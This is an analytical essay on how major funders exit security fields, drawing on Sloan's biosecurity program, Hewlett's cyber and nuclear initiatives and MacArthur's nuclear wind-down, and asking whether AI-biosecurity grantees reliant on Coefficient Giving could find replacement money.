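# When a Major Funder Leaves: Exits and Replacement Money in Security Philanthropy and AI-Biosecurity

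## Who pays for AI-biosecurity work, and what counts as a funder exit

AI-biosecurity is work on biological risks that artificial intelligence may raise or help to reduce, such as the chance that a chatbot helps someone build a pandemic virus. Small nonprofits and university groups that depend on grants do much of this work. A few donors supply most of those grants, and the largest is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Most AI-biosecurity organizations have not yet lost their main funder, but organizations in neighboring fields have, with anywhere from years of warning to none. Their experience can help show whether a grantee that relies on one large donor can find other money for the same work, in time and on acceptable terms, when that donor leaves.

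### What AI-biosecurity organizations do

Building a virus from an AI-generated design still takes real laboratory skill. But the technical barriers keep dropping, according to NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a US nonprofit with a biosecurity program), and AI agents are getting better at reading the literature, designing experiments and interpreting the data. Four kinds of work recur across the field:

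- Testing AI models: researchers write exams that measure how much a model knows about dangerous biology, and whether it could help someone misuse that knowledge.
- Detecting outbreaks: teams sequence the genetic material in wastewater and other samples, hoping to spot a new pathogen before hospitals fill up.
- Screening DNA orders: companies that manufacture DNA check what a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, while nonprofits develop the standards and software for those checks.
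- Policy research: think tanks and university centers advise governments on laboratory rules, weapons treaties and the regulation of AI models.

Some groups do more than one kind of this work. SecureBio, a US nonprofit, builds tools that measure AI models' biological risks and also runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing. A donor could stop funding one of these projects but not the other.

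### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, investigates and recommends grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the same grants appear on both organizations' lists. One example is a $5.1 million grant in August 2024 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Open Philanthropy filed it under biosecurity and Good Ventures filed it under risks from advanced AI, which suggests that the field's boundaries are loose.

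In June 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page put the biosecurity fund's total giving at more than 140 grants and $260 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, gives annual figures of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The page's total is probably out of date, because those three years alone come to at least $245 million and the program began five years before COVID-19. The 2026 figure is already more than five times the 2024 figure, but it covers all biosecurity work, including respirators, air disinfection and other projects that have little to do with AI.

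How much the field depends on Open Philanthropy is harder to measure, but *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) allows a rough count of grantees. It collects news from sixteen organizations that work on global catastrophic biological risks, including Open Philanthropy itself. At least six of the other fifteen have received Open Philanthropy money: SecureBio, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Blueprint Biosecurity, Brown University's Pandemic Center and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund.

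AI-biosecurity work has other sources of money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has recommended unrestricted funding for SecureBio and points donors to a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. AI developers pay for some testing. *Latest from the FMF*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the Forum's AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, an exam for AI models. Employees and investors who own shares in AI developers may also become large donors. Governments spend far more than any of these funders, but mostly on work outside AI-biosecurity. In October 2026, the Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK government and UKRI invest £54m to tackle biosecurity threats* announced 18 projects, including work on livestock vaccines and antibiotic resistance.

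Coefficient Giving is not leaving either. In November 2026, Reid (2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Good Ventures was speeding up its giving overall, partly because it expects more money to come from other donors. Oehlsen gives a similar reason for growth in AI safety and biosecurity: organizations need time to hire and plan, so a grant today prepares them to use later donors' money well. The reasoning is sensible, but this growth is risky for grantees. An organization that doubles its staff on one donor's money also doubles the amount others must replace if that donor leaves, and the expected new donors may come late or prefer other causes.

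### Three forms of exit

A funder exit is a donor's decision or failure that ends its support for a field, a cause or a group of grantees. Scholars of philanthropy have not settled on a definition. In *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy*, Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the ending of funding relationships in general. They count even a time-limited grant that stops on the expected date as an "embedded" exit. They interviewed 47 people with experience at 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation, and were struck that many did not think of such endings as exits. The interviewees have a point, because if every expired grant counts, a healthy foundation is exiting all the time and the word no longer identifies the event that grantees worry about.

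In a planned exit, the donor announces the end in advance and pays final grants over a set period, as the MacArthur Foundation did when it left nuclear security. In a collapse, the donor can no longer pay what it promised. This happened in 2022 to the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that depended on the fortunes behind a cryptocurrency exchange. In a narrowing, which is quieter, the donor keeps or raises its total giving but moves money from some causes to other recipients. Good Ventures did this in 2024.

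These forms can overlap. A foundation that leaves one field on a published schedule and spends the savings on another has both made a planned exit and narrowed. When both labels fit, "planned exit" is more useful because grantees can act on the schedule.

A solvent donor can also give very short notice. Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, interviewed 19 people who had been through foundation exits. One described learning of a board's decision about three weeks before a conference that all the grantees would attend, and staff had to tell them that no further money was coming. It must have felt like a collapse to those grantees, but the foundation had changed its priorities under a tight program budget and had not gone bankrupt. Unlike an insolvent donor, which can do very little, a solvent one can still change its mind, extend a grant or introduce grantees to other donors.

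Le Cornu and colleagues instead sort exits by cause. Besides embedded exits, they describe "organic" exits, which emerge along the way as priorities or results change, and "forced" exits, which follow from events outside the foundation's control. Forced exits include collapses, but also the death of a trustee or a political climate that makes the work impossible. That scheme better explains why a donor left, but for a grantee deciding what to do next, it matters more whether final payments will arrive and whether the donor might return.

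### Endings that fall short of an exit

Foundations often decline to renew individual grants without leaving the field. A donor that rejects a think tank's second application while funding three similar think tanks has made a judgment about that applicant. The think tank may suffer as badly as it would if the donor had left, but its prospects are different because the donor still wants the work and the think tank can reapply with a better proposal.

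A funder can also change strategy and keep its grantees. One foundation officer told Le Cornu and colleagues about a program that moved from designing marine protected areas to running them. Many grantees "shifted gears" and stayed, some dropped out, and new ones came in. Some interviewees called such changes "mini exits", though the label overstates what happened to most of the groups involved.

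Suppose a donor keeps its biosecurity budget at the same level but moves it from policy groups to laboratories. Total spending would not show the change, but the donor has ended support for a whole group of grantees, and a policy group cannot quickly become a laboratory. This is a funder exit for the policy groups, and narrowing is the closest of the three forms, even though the donor would truthfully say that it never left biosecurity. It is not an exit if strong policy proposals can still win grants, though fewer do. In that case, the donor has raised its bar and the policy groups face more competition for less money.

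Coefficient Giving is an example of this gray area. Its fund page lists sequencing to detect pathogens and far-UVC light, which disinfects the air in occupied rooms, among the things its grantees work on. But in its spring call for applications, *Request for Proposals* (2026), Coefficient Giving placed both outside the fund's core priorities and warned applicants that it was "much less likely to fund" them. The core priorities were safeguards on AI and DNA synthesis, equipment and air treatment that slow transmission, policy work, and training for newcomers to the field. On the definition above, this is a change of strategy, because the fund would still consider exceptional proposals and the same call invited advocacy for government spending on detection. A nonprofit that only does sequencing should still treat the warning as an early sign of narrowing, while SecureBio has more room to adjust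 because it also does AI testing.

### General support, restricted grants and final grants

How an exit affects an organization depends partly on the kind of grant it loses. A grantee may spend general operating support on any part of its charitable work, including rent, accounting and fundraisers' salaries. A restricted grant pays for a named project. Open Philanthropy has given SecureBio both kinds, with $4 million in general support, $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory and $1.42 million over three years for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy's smaller grants include $43,484 for a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention and $7,500 for a networking event. Losing a restricted grant ends one project, while losing general support puts every project at risk because they all depend on the same office and managers.

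General support is plausibly also the hardest money to replace, since new donors usually have a project in mind and seldom want to cover another organization's operating costs. The claim is common, but the evidence usually given for it is thin. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) lists it among the key findings of a survey that 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed. The detailed results trace it to one nonprofit employee, and the study interviewed only two nonprofits.

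A tie-off grant is a last grant meant to help the grantee adjust to the end of support. Nearly every exit that Kibbe studied included final grants of some kind. Funders and grantees were happiest when the money was generous and flexible and grantees had a say in the plan. Paying for fundraising consultants worked less well. One foundation had created most of the organizations in its program, and they had depended on it for years before it paid, on very short notice, for consultants to teach them to raise money elsewhere. The officer in charge doubted that any of those engagements had succeeded.

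Donors and grantees also report final support differently. In Behrens and Gordillo's survey, 64 percent of foundations said they had helped grantees build capacity during an exit, but only 6 percent of nonprofits said they had received such help. The gap suggests that a grantee should get the terms of any tie-off grant in writing, though it doesn't prove that foundations exaggerate, because the two groups were not describing the same exits.

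### Anchor funders and the problem of replacement

An anchor funder is a donor so large in its field that others cannot quickly cover its share. Kibbe found that exits were hardest where the funder had played a central role, given much more than anyone else, and stopped earlier than grantees expected. Part of the difficulty starts long before the exit. One funder told her that its central role had made other donors harder to attract, because they saw that the field already had a patron. The departure can then drive away other money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations, notes that a grantee may have used the departing donor's money to qualify for matching grants, and that program staff at other foundations fear their own leaders will start to question the field. Grantees can therefore lose more than the money the anchor funder gave them.

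An organization's survival is also a poor measure of whether replacement funding has worked. Kibbe describes an initiative that the board saw as a five-year commitment and the staff saw as a ten-year one. The board ended it after five years. Only two of the initiative's ten grantees continued the work as planned, though Kibbe does not say that the other eight closed. A biosecurity group might keep its name and office by switching from outbreak detection to AI testing, leaving nobody to do the detection.

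Biosecurity has lost a major private donor before. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent about $44 million on a biosecurity program between 2000 and 2010 and then ended it; the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also funded such work and left. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, an early review from its Open Philanthropy days, records two views of what came next. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, said in 2013 that few private funders had stepped in in the three years since Sloan left. Paula Olsiewski, who was a program director at Sloan, said that many of the groups it had funded were still working on related issues. She had an interest in reporting a good outcome, but both accounts can be true. Groups found ways to carry on, and no private donor of Sloan's size took its place until Open Philanthropy began its own program around 2015. Sloan had been spending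 roughly $4 million a year. Replacing Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund at its 2026 rate would take more than thirty times as much.

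## Why foundations leave security fields

Sloan left biosecurity because its ten-year funding cycle had ended. Outside a few long-running programs, Sloan typically funds an area in ten-year cycles, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), a charity evaluator's notes from an interview with her. Olsiewski also said she thought a bioterrorist attack was no less likely in 2013 than it had been in 2001. Donors often leave for reasons that have more to do with themselves than with the risk, so a grantee that watches only the risk can miss signs that a funder is about to leave.

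### Five reasons, and how much notice each gives

A time limit fixed at the start gives grantees the most notice. Sloan's grantees could have guessed their end date years ahead from the foundation's habits. Such limits had become more common by the 2010s, at least among family foundations. *Exit Strategies* (2017), a special issue of the philanthropy journal *The Foundation Review*, reports that an estimated 19 percent of family foundations created between 2010 and 2014 planned to spend their whole endowment, compared with 3 percent of those created before 1970. Grantees can still misread a limit, because one extension leads them to hope for another.

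Other donors leave after judging that their money cannot achieve the goal. MacArthur left nuclear security after an evaluation, but a board can reach the same view on its own. According to the John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking*, the fund's board admired its disarmament grantees but decided in 2001 that a foundation of its size could influence environmental policy more than governments' nuclear decisions. The fund had made 482 disarmament grants since 1987, totaling $16.5 million, an average of about $34,000.

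A grantee can anticipate this kind of exit if the donor commissions a review or if the policy the donor wants has stalled. The grantee's own progress reports are a poor guide. In a nuclear program at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California funder, grantees claimed in the vast majority of their reports to have met or exceeded targets, such as the number of conferences held, even though many of the program's policy goals had become unattainable. A donor acting on a review is seldom in a hurry, so notice can be a year or more.

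Foundations may leave a field because new leaders want new programs, or because a donor has too little time to oversee everything it funds. Good Ventures cited limited attention and reputation among its reasons for dropping causes in 2024. The usual signs of a coming exit are a new president, a strategic review or the departure of the program officer who championed the work. Asking the program officer may not help. *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) admits that the foundation staff who must announce an exit often don't understand the decision or can't control it. Notice to grantees ranges from none to a year or more.

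A donor that loses its wealth may have to cut or end its grants even if it still supports the work. If the fortune is in a listed company, grantees can follow the share price, but it can fall faster than a nonprofit can cut its spending. In milder cases, the donor stays in the field but has less to give. The FTX Future Fund was a severe case, and its grantees had almost no notice.

Fear for reputation is the hardest reason to document, since a donor that wants to avoid attention has little reason to announce it. Funders do consider controversy when they enter a field. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), which explains a large biosecurity grant, lists the risk that some work on global catastrophic risks "may be controversial". Bad press about a grantee, or about the donor's other grants, is the obvious warning sign, and the donor will probably give little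 notice before leaving.

### Sloan's biosecurity program

According to the Sloan Foundation, its $44 million program began a year before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and the early grants went to preparedness. Sloan helped fund the development of Ready.gov, the US government's emergency-preparedness campaign, and an Interpol program that trained police to prevent bioterrorism. It also funded the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a think tank now called the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

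Other grants dealt with the misuse of biology. Sloan paid for the Fink Committee report, which described kinds of experiments that could be dangerous and called for scientists to take more responsibility for them. It funded a World Health Organization program that produced guidance on the same theme. It also worked to keep companies from selling the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail order, and Olsiewski partly credited this work for later US government guidance on DNA sales. DNA screening is now a core part of AI-biosecurity, so Sloan helped start work that continued after its funding ended.

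The foundation credits the program with drawing so much attention to biological threats that federal biodefense funding rose by more than 2,000 percent between 2000 and 2010. That is hard to accept, because the anthrax attacks are a far more obvious cause, and Olsiewski herself told GiveWell that such attacks are what push politicians to act. *Preparing for Bioterrorism* (Gronvall, 2012), a book-length history of the program, presents Sloan as a leader in the field. Its account calls for some caution because Gronvall worked at the Center for Biosecurity, one of Sloan's key grantees, which also published the book.

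After 2010 the center depended on its host and on the government. In the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012), staff thanked the hospital system for support that let them stay independent. But by 2017 the center relied heavily on federal grants and contracts. These took up much of its senior staff's time and, in Open Philanthropy's view, made the center less candid and less influential. Open Philanthropy was justifying its own grant when it wrote this, but the center's staff reviewed the text before publication.

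Private money was scarce in those years. When Coefficient Giving first surveyed the field, it knew of only one philanthropic funder with a dedicated biosecurity program, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which had spent about $1.5 million on it in 2011. The Rockefeller Foundation's $21 million program for disease surveillance networks had ended that year. The US government spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but less than a tenth of that went to programs solely for biosecurity.

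Large private funding took about six years to return to the center. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.7 million for a leadership program in October 2016, then $16 million over three years in January 2017. The second grant came to $5.3 million a year, as much as the center's whole annual budget before the grant. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise only to about $8 million, because part of the grant would replace UPMC's support and let staff turn down less useful contracts. On those figures, Open Philanthropy would fund two-thirds of the center's work, replacing some of its dependence on government with dependence on one donor.

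### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

Hewlett was more explicit than Sloan about what should happen after it left. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *The Cyber Initiative*, the foundation set out in 2014 to create a field that could sustain itself, knowing that it could not solve cybersecurity in a decade. The field was cyber policy, which covers encryption, surveillance and internet governance as well as computer security. Few people at the time understood both the technology and the policy. Hewlett committed to five years, extended the program for another five, and funded more than 100 grantees.

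Hewlett spent $163.6 million on the program, nearly all of it through 344 grants. It began with $15 million each for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, which together made up more than a quarter of the total. From 2017, it moved its think tank money into larger, longer and more flexible grants to fewer groups, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

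These figures come from the *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation*, which Hewlett commissioned from the consulting firm Informing Change. The firm reviewed internal memos, earlier evaluations and scans of the field, used survey data that another firm had collected, and interviewed Hewlett staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. Many of the people it relied on had received money from Hewlett. The firm published the evaluation in October 2023, about two months before the program ended, so it could not assess how grantees managed without Hewlett.

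The evaluators found that the field was stronger and better connected than in 2014. Enrollment in cyber programs had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, other universities had started their own programs, and many interviewees were confident that the academic centers would last. The evaluators said it was unclear whether think tanks and other nonacademic groups had enough funding to survive Hewlett's departure. Unlike think tanks, universities can support popular programs with tuition.

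Hewlett had also hoped to attract other funders, but there is little sign that enough came. The evaluators at Informing Change described Hewlett as one of few funders in the field and among the largest, and their executive summary names no donor ready to take over its share. Some interviewees thought others would have been more likely to join if Hewlett had approached them early as partners, and that its huge first grants may have made other funders' money seem unnecessary. Kibbe heard much the same from a funder that had dominated its own field. The evaluators also gave the case for going first, which is that few foundations will risk money on results that are uncertain and hard to measure. Both points can be right, since a foundation can make the first grants and still look for partners long before it leaves.

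The Hewlett Foundation's own statement, *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, is more optimistic, and ends by predicting that what grantees and funders built will "persist and thrive". The foundation also concedes that it is hard to tell whether its grants created the surge of interest in cyber policy or benefited from it, and answers that they did both.

### Earlier losses in nuclear security

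Nuclear security had lost major funders well before MacArthur left. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes a golden age of foundation support in the 1970s and 1980s that faded after the Cold War. A much sharper loss came when the W. Alton Jones Foundation broke up in September 2001 (MDWiki, *W. Alton Jones Foundation*). Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace and security program, called Jones a crucial foundation (Benedict, 2004) and estimated that it had given $10 million to $12 million of the roughly $40 million the whole field received each year.

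Grantees could hardly have predicted the break-up. In The Hook's *Lost foundation*, a local press report from Charlottesville, Virginia, where Jones was based, former employees recalled learning of it on the day of the press release. The founder's descendants were dividing the $400 million endowment among three new foundations and would not explain why. One former employee suspected that the siblings disagreed about what to fund, and another that the family thought the staff had too much control. The foundation promised to honor its existing commitments, but the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* still lost its third-largest funder without warning.

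The Hook also quoted two experts who disagreed about how much this mattered. The head of an association of small foundations saw no serious problem, because the country had 59,000 foundations and no shortage of funds for good causes. Loren Renz, who studied foundations at the Foundation Center, replied in effect that nuclear proliferation was a specialized subject and funding it well took expert staff. Events over the next few years supported Renz's view. Benedict reported that share prices had plunged and that the foundations still in the field could not make up for Jones's departure.

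A much larger donor had just arrived. NTI, which made large grants for nuclear security at the time, started in 2001 at about $50 million a year, more than the whole field had been receiving. But it often spent the money on reducing supplies of nuclear material directly, for example by moving highly enriched uranium out of laboratories in the former Yugoslavia, and US policy groups got fewer grants than they had expected. By 2003 its funding had fallen to about $25 million a year. The field's total budget had probably still grown, but that did not help a think tank that had lost its Jones grant, because new money replaces lost money only if it pays for the same work.

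Hewlett's Nuclear Security Initiative shows that grantees may not expect a funder to leave even when it planned a temporary program. The initiative grew out of an exploratory grant in 2007 and closed in 2015. Hewlett spent $24.7 million on it from a budget for special projects, outside its main programs, but did not make clear to grantees, or even to its own staff, that it was temporary. A favorable midcourse evaluation and an extension then raised hopes that the money would continue. In 2013 Hewlett decided to close the program because its priorities had shifted and the prospects for nuclear policy had worsened.

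Hewlett gave grantees a year's notice before the final grants, and gave some of the most important ones more general support than usual. Yet the decision "caught the field by surprise", according to The Foundation Review's article on the exit. Organizations had to move resources from programs to fundraising while the United States and Iran were approaching a nuclear agreement. The article's admission that Hewlett could have signaled its plans better is fairly credible, because two of its four authors worked for the foundation and the other two for an evaluation firm it had hired. Hewlett also urged other donors to stay, and in its last years joined four of them in a new partnership, including MacArthur, which has since left too.

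### What the research on exits can tell a grantee

Most advice on how funders should leave a field comes from funders who have left one. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) is based on earlier studies and on interviews with 30 leaders of 17 foundations, conducted between November 2015 and January 2016. The California Endowment commissioned the research to plan its exit from a ten-year program in poor communities. The Endowment employed two of the three authors and was one of the 17 foundations, and its advisers chose the interviewees.

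The leaders wanted foundations to start planning their exit when they design a program. They advised talking about the end from the beginning and telling grantees "yes", "no" or "we don't know", but never "maybe", which creates false hope. Several suggested independent evaluations, because grantees and program officers both have an interest in describing progress favorably. They also recommended bringing in other funders before the end. By their own account, few had put enough money or staff time into doing that from the start, although replacement money is what a grantee needs most.

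The advice is sensible, and Hewlett's nuclear program would have gone better if the foundation had followed it, but the evidence that it works is weak. Cao Yu and colleagues acknowledge that only a handful of their interviewees had been through a complete exit from this kind of program. The programs were mostly local, with staff who worked closely with residents, whereas a biosecurity think tank has no local community to take over its work. The biggest weakness is that the researchers conclude that partners will support an exit if the funder explains it well, but they interviewed only funders, not grantees. A foundation president can say whether an exit felt respectful, but usually won't know which grantees laid off staff two years later.

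Later work has partly corrected this. Bell and colleagues drew on focus groups and interviews with grantees as well as foundation staff. They recommend reducing grants over at least a year, with gentler terms for the grantees that would suffer most, but don't settle how early a funder should give notice. Early notice can alarm a field before the exit is certain, while late notice leaves grantees less time to recover. Late notice is usually worse for grantees, because they can prepare for an exit that never happens but cannot get back the months they would have spent looking for money.

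### Time limits and risks that do not end

The argument for time limits is that they make a foundation decide what it can finish. According to Cao Yu and colleagues, a deadline can sharpen a foundation's focus on building things that will last after it leaves. Hewlett, for example, expected to end its Cyber Initiative, so it invested in university programs that had a good chance of continuing. A deadline also frees money for other problems and may encourage other donors to join.

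The argument against time limits is that security risks have no end date. The danger of bioterrorism did not fall when Sloan's ten years ended, and Olsiewski thought public pressure for protection fades when several years pass without an attack. Private money is most useful then, but a fixed schedule may cut it off. Deadlines can also encourage unrealistic plans. Hewlett's nuclear program set more than 100 targets, and events soon overtook many of them. Cao Yu and colleagues themselves warn that a time limit can promote a false sense of closure, and suggest that foundations keep the date flexible. MacArthur did this in its work with local communities, continuing with half of them beyond its original ten-year commitment.

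The objection is strongest for work that has to go on indefinitely. A donor can pay once for a report on dangerous experiments or for the first version of a DNA-screening standard, and leave something useful behind. Testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge has to be repeated, because developers keep releasing new models and last year's results are of little use in judging them. Outbreak detection works only as long as the sequencing continues. A ten-year grant program can build either capability, but someone else has to agree to pay the running costs before the program ends. Most AI-biosecurity nonprofits have no equivalent of the hospital system that helped Sloan's main think tank with those costs.

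## A planned exit: MacArthur and nuclear security

The Chicago-based John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation gave nuclear security groups almost three years between announcing its exit and making its last payments. Hewlett had given a year's notice of its final nuclear grants, and W. Alton Jones had given none. MacArthur was also solvent, spent about $30 million on a final program and hired evaluators to ask grantees how they were coping. AI-biosecurity groups would be unlikely to get better terms if their main funder left, so MacArthur's exit helps show how much replacement money a field can find when it has time to look.

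### Three decades of grants and a "Big Bet"

The MacArthur Foundation's program summary *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's earlier giving to nuclear security at $460 million over three decades. The foundation had previously counted more than 1,700 grants worth over $443 million, but that total included work on security in Asia, so the strictly nuclear share was probably smaller.

In 2015 the foundation began to concentrate on a few "Big Bets", time-limited programs aimed at transformative change. Nuclear security was the third, after climate change and the overuse of prisons in the United States. The goal was much narrower than nuclear security as a whole. MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their existing stockpiles.

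Under the plan, grantees would develop policy proposals, bring together experts and officials from rival countries, and strengthen the organizations that did this work. This would help make the "nuclear regime" (the treaties, agreements and habits through which countries limit nuclear weapons) more stable by 2025. That stability would allow governments to negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

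Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations under this strategy. The grants funded work on subjects including the US Congress, Iran, North Korea, civilian nuclear fuel and relations with Russia. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, MacArthur put more money into defending existing treaties but did not change the outcomes it expected.

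### What the 2020 evaluation judged

These figures come from *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, by Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) at ORS Impact, a consulting firm that had been MacArthur's evaluation partner since 2017. The evaluators used interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of legislation to assess whether the strategy was on course for its 2025 and 2030 goals, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether political opportunities remained.

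The evaluators found progress on the first step. Grantees had produced many credible proposals and kept talks going between hostile governments. They had also contributed to decisions by individual countries, such as the US decisions to close a plutonium fuel facility in South Carolina and to study whether submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons. But most gains on the wider regime were "palliative", meaning they slowed a decline. The United States had withdrawn from three major agreements, and a proposed treaty to end production of weapons material had stalled. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" from the grants to either goal.

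They were less sure why. Politics had been hostile, but they also thought their data might be insufficient or MacArthur's plan might have gaps that the foundation could fix. They listed remaining opportunities, including Japan's stated commitment to dispose of its plutonium and the need for rules on new types of reactor.

In its summary of the evaluation, the MacArthur Foundation described the findings as one of several inputs for staff and the board. It added that the evaluators had not set out to assess the wider nuclear field or grantees' efforts in general, and that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report".

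The evaluation's findings gave MacArthur good reason to drop or rewrite its strategy on weapons-usable material, but much weaker reason to leave nuclear security, because nobody had asked whether other nuclear work deserved funding. The foundation could instead have chosen a more modest goal, moved the deadline or returned to the broader grantmaking it had done before 2015.

The design of the Big Bet explains the decision better. Valerie Chang, the program's head, said MacArthur decided to wind down based on a midpoint review that every Big Bet underwent, according to Inside Philanthropy's trade press report *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The Big Bet had replaced MacArthur's older nuclear grantmaking, so grantees apparently had no broader program to fall back on when it failed its review. MacArthur also had a new president who was reviewing the foundation's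 priorities, which may have made leaving easier.

A biosecurity donor could repeat this by tying its whole program to a goal such as a treaty on DNA synthesis by a fixed date. Its grantees might do excellent work and still lose their funding because governments failed to agree.

### The announcement and the final grants

Kalionzes and Schlater, who both ran nuclear grants at MacArthur, write in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop its nuclear grantmaking, once it had a plan for the final program. Early in 2021 they and Chang published a reflection on the review, *Impactful Grantees and Political Conditions*, which praised grantees for "a deep and critical impact" and described the strategy as "evolving". They warned that support would look different over the next few years, but did not say it would end. They also wrote that Joe Biden's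 election was probably not enough to rescue the Big Bet's timetable, which might have worried a careful reader.

MacArthur announced its exit in February 2021. Later writers date the announcement to June or July, so the news may have taken months to reach people outside MacArthur's circle. In a second reflection that year, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater called the conversations with longtime colleagues "extraordinarily difficult".

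MacArthur named the final program the Capstone and divided most of the money among four purposes:

- Preserve: $12.8 million in flexible support for ten organizations that the rest of the field relied on.
- Cultivate: $5.5 million for 13 grantees to bring in people from a wider range of backgrounds.
- Innovate: $4.3 million for five grantees to challenge deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack.
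- Lead: $3.1 million for five grantees to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power to limit climate change.

About $4 million more went to grants outside these groups. The foundation made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and its last payments at the end of 2023. The funded projects were due to finish by mid-2024.

MacArthur therefore spent as much on the three purposes meant to change the field as on keeping its core organizations going. It hoped that a more diverse field would do better in policy debates and fundraising. But new projects also need replacement funding, and they have less of a record to show donors. The Innovate grantees, for example, had about two years, which the evaluators of the final program considered little time to produce much rigorous research.

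Some grantees used their grants in ways that could help them after the money ran out. Chang and her coauthors describe one that used a multi-year general support grant to win matching funds from an individual donor. Another proposed putting its final award into an endowment to fund a nuclear policy fellowship permanently. Both ideas would suit a biosecurity group that received a large tie-off grant, although an endowment large enough for a fellowship would not pay for a laboratory or a team of model testers.

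### How large was the gap?

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) contains the most detailed forecast. Alexandra Toma had worked in philanthropy for more than 15 years, including at the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. She used the group's data but wrote in her own name. She estimated that private donors gave the nuclear field about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from MacArthur.

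Toma expected little change in the total until after 2023, because the Capstone would still pay out about $10 million a year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants, was starting a nuclear program at the same time, and she expected it to give around $10 million a year. That would replace all but about $5 million of MacArthur's $15 million, leaving the field with about $42 million.

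Two other estimates, from the Peace and Security Funding Index and ORS Impact, put MacArthur's share much higher, at about half. Longview quoted both in its program announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*. The table compares them with Toma's figure and two estimates made since the exit began.

| Estimate | Period | Private nuclear funding a year | MacArthur's share |
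|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Funding Index | 2018 | $51.9 million | 54 percent |
| ORS Impact | Before the exit | $81 million | 45 percent |
| Toma | Before the exit | About $47 million | About 32 percent |
| *Updates on the EA Catastrophic Risk Landscape* | After FTX's collapse | Perhaps $30 million | Not given |
| Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* | 2026 | About $45 million | None |

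The two higher shares imply that MacArthur gave $28 million or $36 million a year. Its own records show $100.8 million over almost six years, or $17 million to $18 million a year, which is much closer to Toma's figure. Some databases may count a multi-year grant in full in the year the donor awards it, which could explain the difference. A third of the field's money is the better estimate of MacArthur's share in a typical year.

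Toma herself called the totals misleading. Her map of donors and grantees showed that MacArthur supported some of the largest nuclear organizations and several that had few other major funders. A recovery in the field's total funding would help those groups only if some of the new money reached them.

### What Longview gave

Longview looked like a strong replacement. It hired Carl Robichaud to run the program. He had managed the second-largest nuclear grant program at Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. Longview's program began with a $1.6 million grant to the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank that works on both biological and nuclear threats.

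But Longview had promised less than Toma's forecast assumed. It announced grants "potentially totalling up to $10 million initially" and said the program had no fixed budget, while Toma counted $10 million every year. She may have known more than Longview had published, and she listed its future giving among her uncertainties, but most readers would have remembered the reassuring figure of $5 million.

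Longview also depended heavily on one source. By July 2022 it had received $15 million from the FTX Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*. The Open Philanthropy money was a two-year grant for Robichaud's nuclear grantmaking. A later post on the same forum, *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, says the Future Fund was going to supply about $10 million a year for nuclear work. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in December Longview updated its announcement to say that its grant sizes were "to be determined" while it looked for new funders.

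In 2023, the year of MacArthur's last payments, Longview had about $500,000 to spend on nuclear policy, a twentieth of what Toma had expected. Open Philanthropy chose not to make up the difference because it had raised its standards for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and on biosecurity, where it contributed to the growth in funding.

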